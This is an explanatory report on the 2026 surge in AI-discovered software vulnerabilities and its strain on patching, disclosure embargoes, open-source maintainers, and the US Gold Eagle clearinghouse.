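On 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for the year. CVE.ICU, a separate tracker, counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. By either count, the total was already more than double that of 2025, with seven weeks of the year left. Two months earlier, the forecast for all of 2026 had been 96,000.

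However, a CVE record comes at the end of a long process. Many reports are wrong or repeat each other, and some describe a real bug that has no effect on security. Not every valid report leads to a CVE identifier, because a company may fix a flaw its own staff found and not disclose it. The numbers of reports, valid reports and CVE records can therefore grow at very different rates.

Early figures from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, show four times as many vulnerability reports between January and March 2026 as in the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The number of people sending reports more than doubled, and nobody sent more than about 3% of the total, so the increase did not come from a few people. But Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thought that disclosures in early 2026 were largely "AI slop", meaning worthless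 AI-written reports. The fourfold rise is therefore a better measure of how much maintainers had to read than of how many flaws their software had.

Fixes are stronger evidence, because developers seldom fix bugs that do not exist. Mozilla fixed 76 security bugs in its Firefox browser in March and 423 in April, and attributed the increase to its work with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. But Firefox has a large paid team, and a volunteer could not be expected to keep up with a similar increase.

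AI's share of the year's CVE records is uncertain. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck estimated that AI was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". But VulnCheck attributed only 1,061 flaws to AI in its study of the first half of the year, according to The Next Web, a few per cent of the records from those months. The true number is probably much higher, because finders do not always say which tools they used. Some of the increase also came from a handful of vendors, such as Oracle and the router company Totolink, that published many flaws.

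### What kinds of flaw AI finds

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the main results for January to August:

| | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can run their own code remotely | 50% | 26% |
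| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |

Google assigned the risk ratings itself. About 3% of the flaws in each group were rated above medium, so AI seems to have found more medium-risk flaws and fewer trivial ones, but not a larger share of the worst. The number of high-risk flaws from all sources still rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

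Google warned that the pattern probably reflects researchers' choice of targets, since they often point their AI agents at critical systems. It also said that public data misses many AI-found flaws. The 50% is therefore not the chance that the next AI-found flaw will be this dangerous.

Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Google thought most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch, possibly because AI tools help attackers study the patch and write an attack. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

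VulnCheck's figures are less alarming. Of the 1,061 flaws it attributed to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity concluded that AI was, so far, more likely to help defenders than attackers. But VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in six months, while Google counted only 141 in eight months, so the two must define or detect exploitation very differently. Attacks on recent flaws may also come to light later. In November, for example, attackers exploited a flaw in Drupal, a system for running websites, that Anthropic's scanner had found. CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it, according to Kovacs's *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (2026).

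### Project Glasswing's backlog

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that only part of this work is visible from outside. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products, while Anthropic reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that Anthropic combined Glasswing with another programme in October to create three levels of access.

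By then the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That total probably includes flaws in partners' own products, because Anthropic's public figures are much smaller. The table combines them from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026):

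| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 5,008 (26 August) | 6,376 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as disclosed to the maintainer | 2,096 | 5,087 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Maintainers fixed 217 flaws, about 4% of those they had heard about. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic did not update the ledger between May and September and could be slow to record fixes. VulnCheck's comparison of the fixes with all 37,966 findings makes the project look like a failure because most of those findings were candidates that nobody had checked yet, so maintainers could not have fixed them.

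Checking the findings causes the first delay. Outside reviewers checked 1,368 candidates between 26 August and 2 November, or about 20 a day. At that rate, checking the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the model found nothing else.

Maintainers then have to check the reports themselves. The reviewers confirmed 94% of the candidates they looked at, but the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Both judgments can be right, because a bug can be real even if attackers cannot use it. VulnCheck also complained that Anthropic's open-source scanner leaves validation to maintainers. The ledger had about 1,000 more entries than reviewers had checked, which suggests that some reports skipped the outside review.

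Organizations still have to install fixes after vendors release them. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and hurried patching may have caused them. But that month Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, thought the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked.

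### Two finders, one flaw

Overload and rediscovery make each other worse. Maintainers with a long queue take longer to fix each flaw, so they need longer embargoes, but long embargoes are becoming less likely to hold because someone else may find the same flaw before the fix is ready.

In April 2026 Stanley, who works on open-source projects, asked the oss-security mailing list how AI should affect embargoes. Lang, a member of Red Hat's cryptography team, replied that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period, but gave no numbers (Lang, 2026, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). A commercial participant posting as ROI AI had seen little evidence of duplicates, having reported about a dozen flaws to one project without anyone calling them repeats. But another participant, Bachmeyer (2026), pointed out that maintainers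 may have stopped answering such reports.

Glasswing's duplicates rose from two to 1,654 in two months, which also suggests rediscovery. However, some of these duplicates may repeat Anthropic's own earlier findings, which would not show that outsiders were finding the same flaws.

The best-documented case is PHP2Shell, a group of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. They could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes what happened:

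1. On 11 August the security company Calif reported the first flaw under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Another company, Wiz, followed on 24 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on 18 September and sent more ways to attack it.
2. On 20 October the CVE identifiers leaked. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, although distributors were still packaging the fix. Half an hour after the change, Calif accidentally posted a video of a working attack.
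3. On 21 October Chainguard, which supplies ready-to-run packages of open-source software, released versions containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. It had received the patch under embargo.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he released early because attacks had started. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, said it had found no working public exploit and accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo. Lorenc also said that one of the researchers had earlier mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and that Chainguard's team used an AI model to find the same bugs that night. Moussouris said that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosure.

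PHP2Shell became well known partly because so many people found it, so it is weak evidence of how often flaws are rediscovered, but it does show how little information a second finder needs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack.

Stanley also raised the possibility that, if an AI company trains its models on users' conversations, a developer who asks a chatbot for help with a secret flaw might make the flaw easier for later users to find. He suggested that people not use AI to write patches or advisories during an embargo. This would avoid the risk but take a useful tool away from maintainers who are already overloaded. Whether the risk is real depends on the company's data policy and on how long new training takes, which Stanley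 did not know.

### How AI developers disclose what their models find

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published rules for reporting flaws in other people's software:

- Anthropic allows vendors 90 days. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it would publish details no later than 45 days after that, or 135 days after its report.
- OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy of June 2025 has no fixed deadline. OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix.
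- Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, and waits another 30 before publishing technical details if the vendor releases a fix in time. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, joined the trial.

A 90-day deadline works well for one report. If a small project received 34 at once, it would have less than three days for each. OpenAI's approach avoids this by setting no deadline, but a maintainer may then put the work off while other people find the flaw. A better rule might limit how many unfixed reports a project can have at a time and require the finder to send the most dangerous first. The remaining flaws would stay secret for longer, so the finder would need to offer patches as well as reports.

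Google's early announcements look riskier since PHP2Shell. Project Zero wanted downstream vendors to know that a fix was coming, which helps companies that coordinators often miss. But naming a product also tells everyone else where to point an AI model. This barely narrows the search in a product as large as Windows, but in a small library it may help almost as much as a description of the flaw.

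Chris Gibson, who heads FIRST, said he would have liked Anthropic and OpenAI to use the usual process but did not know how it could work at this scale and speed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*, he also noted that these companies benefit commercially from showing how much their models can find. He expected both to become CVE numbering authorities by the end of 2026. Their joining could speed up cataloguing but would not give maintainers more time.

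### Are AI-found flaws already public?

Bachmeyer argues that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws that people find with publicly available models. Similar models tend to produce similar answers, so an attacker may already have found the same flaw without the maintainer knowing. Because secrecy also slows down the patch, Bachmeyer would fix such flaws openly and as fast as possible. Alan Coopersmith listed the Linux kernel project and the developers of three domain name servers as apparently holding similar views.

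Valsorda (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, drawing on his experience leading the security team for the Go programming language. Maintainers used to owe researchers a quick and courteous response because researchers gave them rare insight and kept it confidential. Now maintainers and attackers can both run a model that is as good as almost any researcher, so he thinks embargoes matter much less. The hard part is working out which possible flaws are real.

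On the other side, Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on human trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in more detail, arguing that specialists still have to confirm each flaw, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software, and that they need to trust each other to do this together. Red Hat has an interest in the outcome because distributors benefit from early notice, but Lang's evidence of duplicates also came from Red Hat.

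Bachmeyer assumes too quickly that others know about a flaw because they could find it. Valsorda himself says that attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders telling real flaws from false ones. If so, a confirmed report is still worth keeping secret, because publishing it would save attackers the work of checking whether the flaw is real.

Treating AI-found flaws as public could also deprive reporters of a coordinator's help. CERT/CC declines most flaws that are already public, so analysts who applied Bachmeyer's view literally would turn away the researcher who got no response from the four printer manufacturers if she had used AI to find the flaw.

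### A flaw with one maintainer

If a volunteer who maintains a small software library can fix an AI-found flaw in two days, and nobody else has to prepare anything, a 90-day embargo would only give other people another 88 days to find the flaw. At the 1% daily chance of rediscovery used in the earlier illustrative calculation, the flaw would have about a 93% chance of staying secret for a week, but only about a 40% chance of staying secret for 90 days.

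Bachmeyer and Valsorda are therefore right that a long embargo has little value here. But publishing the report before the fix would still expose users for two days, or for weeks if the volunteer has thirty other reports to read. The maintainer should keep the report private, write the fix immediately and release it the same day. ROI AI opposed publishing reports but accepted that developers could work on a change in public without explaining it. AI tools that study patches make even this practice less safe unless the release follows quickly.

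If the maintainer has no time to write a fix, secrecy protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. The reporter could offer a patch or ask another developer to help privately. If a couple of weeks pass without progress, going public becomes more reasonable, because other people can then help and users can stop using the library.

### A flaw with fifty vendors

Fifty vendors might each make the same mistake in their own code, as vendors did in the MadeYouReset case. If the reporter published on the first day, all fifty could start work at once, but so could attackers. Attackers took four days to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw. Few groups of fifty vendors could all write, test and release fixes that quickly, so Fox's case for private coordination is much stronger here.

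The case for an embargo is also strong when fifty vendors ship the same component, as the late fixes for Copy Fail showed. Red Hat complained that the researchers had told the Linux kernel's developers but not the companies that package Linux. Even an embargo that fails on its last day can give developers time to fix the flaw. PHP2Shell's embargo ended badly, but by then PHP's developers had repaired every version they supported. If Calif had published in August, there would have been no fix.

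Not every embargo should run to its original date. PHP's developers had three separate reports by 18 September and still planned to wait until late October. Bachmeyer suggests treating duplicate reports as a possible signal to drop the embargo and move faster. With fifty vendors, shortening the embargo would be safer than dropping it, perhaps to two weeks after the second report if most fixes are nearly ready. Participants should also agree in advance who decides whether attacks have begun, since Chainguard and the PHP Foundation could not agree on this when they needed to.

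### Akrites and the work of coordination

Few open-source maintainers could manage an embargo among fifty vendors alone. On 25 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, launched Akrites to share this work. The founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Red Hat, and banks and telecoms companies that depend on open-source software. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* argues that a machine can now find a serious flaw in minutes, where an expert once needed weeks, and that maintainers cannot write patches fast enough.

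Akrites provides a shared security incident response team and a standard disclosure process, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The team could be especially useful to small projects that have no security staff. Akrites planned to start accepting reports of AI-found flaws in September (Poireault, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, 2026). Its results are hard to judge so far because there seem to be no public figures for how many reports it has handled or flaws it has helped to fix.

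By June, a similar coalition called Athena, led by Chainguard, had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. It also removes duplicates and sends maintainers their reports in batches, which should save them some reading. But a patch protects most users only after the maintainer accepts it, and the figures do not include how many patches were accepted.

Athena planned to release hardened versions of affected projects before disclosing the flaws. This would protect users of those versions early but, like OpenBSD's early patch for KRACK, might reveal the flaws. Chainguard, also a founding member of Akrites, created the same conflict with its early PHP release. Akrites' standard process will need a clear rule on when members may release a fix early, and some consequence for breaking it.

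The coalitions could also add to the duplication they are trying to reduce. A maintainer might hear about the same flaw from Akrites, Athena and the US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, unless the three compare their reports first.

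## The US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws

Gold Eagle is a voluntary programme through which the US government and private companies are meant to share the work of using AI to find, check and fix flaws. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026, less than three weeks after the Linux Foundation launched Akrites. It has more government backing than the private coalitions, but almost all public information about it dates from its first two months.

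### What the executive order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d), printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA, and to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse has four main tasks:

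- dividing up the scanning of software, so that participants do not all search the same code
- finding flaws and checking that they are real
- coordinating fixes and ranking them by importance
- coordinating the distribution of patches.

The order gave the clearinghouse no new powers and no money of its own. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse used the government's "existing authorities and resources". Section 2(e) directed the budget office to look for grant money, but only for developing AI that detects flaws, not for fixing those flaws. Section 2(f) may help more, because it expanded a federal hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

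The help for small operators that supporters often mention comes mainly from section 2(c), under which CISA is to make security tools easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include the most capable AI models where appropriate. Gold Eagle could send the same organisations advice and patches, but they would still need someone to install the patches.

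### What happens to a report

CISA described the process in a fact sheet on 14 August. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, summarises it, and officials and lawyers have added some details:

1. **Intake.** Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws that people have found with AI. For traditional disclosure, CISA told reporters to keep using VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) from the law firm Wiley Rein.
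2. **Screening.** The software looks for duplicates and helps analysts check whether each flaw is real.
3. **Opening a case.** A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE.
4. **Fixing.** Engineers from industry and government rank the flaws and work on fixes, a senior White House official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.
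5. **Distribution.** Vendors, government agencies and infrastructure operators receive the results. In July, the administrators were still building a system to do this without leaks.

Descriptions of the first two steps conflict. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis from another law firm, describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes only some of them to VINCE. But Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive in August that VINCE would take in the reports, then use automation and AI to rank them for CERT/CC. The difference matters to anyone reporting an unfixed flaw because it determines which organisation holds all the reports.

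The route became less clear in September, when CISA moved its own cases to VINCE-NT and left VINCE to CERT/CC. CISA's cases from Gold Eagle presumably go to VINCE-NT now, but CISA does not seem to have explained this publicly. Some may still go to CERT/CC, as Ruggiero described.

Suppose two companies' AI models find the same flaw in a library that fifty vendors use in their products. Gold Eagle could merge the two reports, confirm the flaw and open one case. The coordinator would still have to trace the fifty vendors, agree on an embargo with them and wait for their fixes, as in any multi-party case. Gold Eagle therefore mostly speeds up the work before coordination, unless its engineers also write many of the patches.

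If the flaw affected only one project and its maintainer was already responding, CERT/CC would usually decline the report or only track it under its rules. Many AI-found flaws in open-source software probably fit that description. No public document seems to explain whether Gold Eagle would help such a maintainer anyway.

### What the government has not disclosed

The administration has not named the companies taking part. Anthropic said it would join, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* cites a White House official as saying the programme would use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws. Without a list of members, outsiders cannot tell how much duplicated scanning the programme could prevent.

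It is also unclear who runs Gold Eagle from day to day. The Treasury leads it, while CISA says it helps run the clearinghouse and the Department of War contributes. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. K&L Gates added that no rules for ranking flaws had been published, and warned that Gold Eagle's timetable could conflict with a company's embargo.

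Researchers may also want to know whether intelligence agencies can use the reports. CISA says flaws reported to it for coordination are exempt from the equities process, in which agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret. A report to the Treasury-led clearinghouse might not count as a report to CISA, at least until it becomes a CISA case. The order requires the Treasury to consult NSA but does not specify whether NSA can see individual reports. A published rule that the exemption covers every report on arrival would remove the doubt.

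In July the White House said that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. No results from the autumn seem to be public, and there are still no published figures for how many reports the programme has received, how many were duplicates, or how many led to a fix. It may have done useful work that coordinators cannot discuss because the flaws are under embargo, but it could publish totals without revealing any individual flaw.

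### The risk of reporting

A company that reports a flaw gives the government evidence that its product or network is insecure. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that this could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The concern is understandable because the Treasury also contains a bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

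The main protection for companies that share information about threats is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. If a company meets its conditions, the law limits the company's liability for sharing, keeps the information out of public records requests and restricts how regulators can use it. The law firm K&L Gates cautioned that the protection is not automatic, and that a company should not assume that sending a report through a university-run platform counts as sharing it with the federal government.

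The law also lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through a series of short extensions. As of November 2026, the latest extension ran only until 11 December, and banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The White House official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

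Independent researchers have weaker legal protection. The Department of Justice tells federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but any administration can change that policy. It also does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, thinks companies may hesitate to report flaws that have no fix yet. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, he called for changing the law to protect companies that report their own problems. This protection should probably cover reporting but not years of inaction afterwards, or a company could use a report to excuse leaving its customers exposed.

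Even a company with full legal protection has to trust the government to keep the report secret. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an intruder got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, in late November, and that FinCEN took part of its network offline. The CIA and FBI had also been breached recently. No public evidence links these breaches to Gold Eagle, but they make it harder to accept security assurances that lack details. The Software Engineering Institute has some advantages as a custodian, because federal rules require research centres of its kind to be independent and generally bar them from competing with private companies.

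### The case for a clearinghouse

The strongest argument for Gold Eagle is that it could save scarce labour. The White House official said the programme would stop people wasting resources on scanning for or fixing the same flaws. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt agreed that duplicate scanning takes time analysts could spend on repairs. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who helped write the ISO standards on disclosure, also sees "real value" in a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected, if it does this well.

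The government may also know things private coordinators do not, such as which industries foreign spies or criminal gangs are trying to break into. It could use this knowledge to tell developers which flaws to fix first. Speed matters because the security company Mandiant found in March that patches came an average of seven days after working attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, expects small infrastructure operators and local governments to benefit most, because they often cannot identify new threats themselves. Shared information could "level the playing field". Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thinks government has an important job in telling people about flaws and what they can do about them.

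Lorenc supports this part of the programme but expects little from the rest. He thinks the worry about telling real flaws from false ones is "probably a bit outdated", since organisations have become better at it with Mythos and similar models. He also doubts that most people will report to Gold Eagle first. He sees it as a place to go when a flaw needs national coordination, which is much the same role CERT/CC and CISA already had.

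### The case against

Moussouris makes the broadest criticism in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, arguing that identifying bugs "was never the bottleneck" and that most of the difficulty is in dealing with them. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs similarly told Muncaster that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". He said federal agencies were already missing deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalogue, which had more than 1,600 entries. Coordination does not provide more engineers or more planned shutdowns for installing patches.

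Anthropic's figures support them. Of the 37,966 findings that VulnCheck counted in November, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn. If Gold Eagle had removed all of these, the total would have fallen by only about 5.5%. Reviewers had not checked most of the rest, and maintainers had fixed only 217.

But this criticism applies less to some parts of the order. Ranking and distributing fixes come after discovery, and a team of engineers that writes patches would help repair more flaws. How much it would help depends on how many engineers Gold Eagle has and whether maintainers accept their work. The government has published no figures on either. If the team is small, Krell is probably right that better reports will mostly join an existing queue.

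Moussouris also objects that a clearinghouse can divide up scanning only among its own members, while researchers elsewhere will keep searching whatever they like. She thinks it is more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. She also doubts that one ranking can suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency, because the answers to two or possibly three of the four questions in BOD 26-04 depend on the organisation.

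A common ranking could still work for part of the job. CISA already publishes a single answer to three of those questions for each flaw, and leaves agencies to judge whether their own systems are exposed. Gold Eagle could similarly tell vendors which fixes to write first and let deployers decide which to install first. This approach would be less ambitious than one list for the whole country, but much more likely to get the priorities right.

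Justin Beals of the compliance company Strike Graph worries that the clearinghouse has no power to compel fixes. He told Muncaster that infrastructure operators need clear responsibility for "who patches what by when", and that the launch statement described no way to hold anyone accountable. However, most coordinators work without such powers, and forcing operators to hurry is also risky. Publishing how long vendors take to respond would put some pressure on them without this risk.

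Others question why the government needed a new programme. Alex Stamos of the AI security company Corridor told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were doing a good job, and that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws. He would restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead. Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also thought it unclear why the government did not give existing structures more resources instead. Moussouris added that the Treasury lacks the trust that CERT/CC and CISA have built with researchers and vendors.

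Several of these critics sell security products or advice, so they have some interest in the outcome. Lorenc does too, because Chainguard's Athena project may compete with Gold Eagle for reports and volunteers. But their doubts about repair capacity fit the public evidence better than the White House's promise of patching at unprecedented speed.

### The agencies behind Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle relies on organisations that were already short of people or money. Axios reported in June 2025 that about 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's workforce, had left since the start of the year. Cybersecurity Dive described CISA as "hollowed out" and said the administration had also frozen many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators. CISA's head of vulnerability response was leaving by October 2026. Automation can let fewer staff remove duplicate reports, but it cannot easily replace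 someone a utility's engineers know and trust.

CERT/CC may have a similar problem. Moussouris said it lacked funding for the analysts a programme of this size would need, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. If a flaw waited 30 days for an analyst, there would be about a 26% chance that someone else would find it before coordination began, assuming the 1% daily chance of rediscovery used in the earlier illustrative calculation.

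On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE Program would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute, and MITRE was still running the programme in April 2026. If the contract had lapsed, existing identifiers would still have worked, but new flaws might soon have had no common number. Without one, duplicate reports of the same flaw are much harder to remove.

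CISA said in September 2026 that it would support the programme "into the foreseeable future" and published a plan to improve its data. According to Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, the plan covers four areas: how the programme is governed, who takes part, the technical systems, and the content of the records. Experts broadly supported these aims but found the plan thin:

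- Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, said it would not solve the biggest problem. A large and growing share of new records do not identify the affected software in a form that other programs can read.
- Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but did not publish the results.
- Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said he would believe in the improvement when he saw it in the data.

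Alrich's point matters most for small operators. A community bank is unlikely to have anyone who can read thousands of records, so it depends on software to match the records to the products it uses. If a record does not identify the product in a form the software can read, the bank may never learn that it needs the patch, even if Gold Eagle's engineers wrote it quickly.

The National Vulnerability Database fills some of these gaps by adding information to CVE records, such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST, which runs it, fell far behind in 2024 and for several months analysed only a small share of new records. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the number of CVE records then more than doubled in 2026. It would be safer if the organisation that assigns each identifier included the product information from the start, rather than relying on NIST to add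 it later.

Spending on these shared services would help foreign vendors, the private coalitions and others who never send anything to Gold Eagle, and it would remain useful if the clearinghouse closed. A new programme can bring in companies and AI models that the older ones lack, but it makes little sense to expand the intake of reports while the organisations that process them are losing staff.

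### What would show whether it works

Moussouris recommends recording how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often the same bugs return, both before and after a new programme starts. Gold Eagle has already started, but it could still reconstruct a baseline from maintainers' records. These figures would help to settle the main disagreements:

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
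| Does it reduce duplicated work? | Duplicates removed before maintainers see them, and the hours saved |
| Does it have enough analysts? | Number of reports waiting, and the typical wait |
| Does it increase repairs? | Patches that maintainers accept, and the time from report to release |
| Does it reach small operators? | Share of small banks and utilities that install urgent fixes on time |
| Can it keep secrets? | Leaks and break-ins, reported once the flaws are public |

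The number of reports received would be a poor measure of Gold Eagle's effect, because it could rise while nothing was being fixed. A short average time to patch could also mislead if Gold Eagle takes the most dangerous flaws, since vendors might have fixed those quickly anyway. A fairer comparison would be between flaws of similar severity, in projects of similar size, that were reported through Gold Eagle, through a private coalition or directly to the maintainer.

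The effect of helping small operators would be easier to test. The government probably cannot assist every rural hospital and water utility at once, so it could choose the first group by lottery and compare how quickly they install urgent patches with how quickly those still waiting do. If the operators with help were much faster, Costello's case would be strong, even if Gold Eagle had done little to reduce duplicated scanning. If they were no faster, the money would be better spent on staff who can visit the operators and install the patches.
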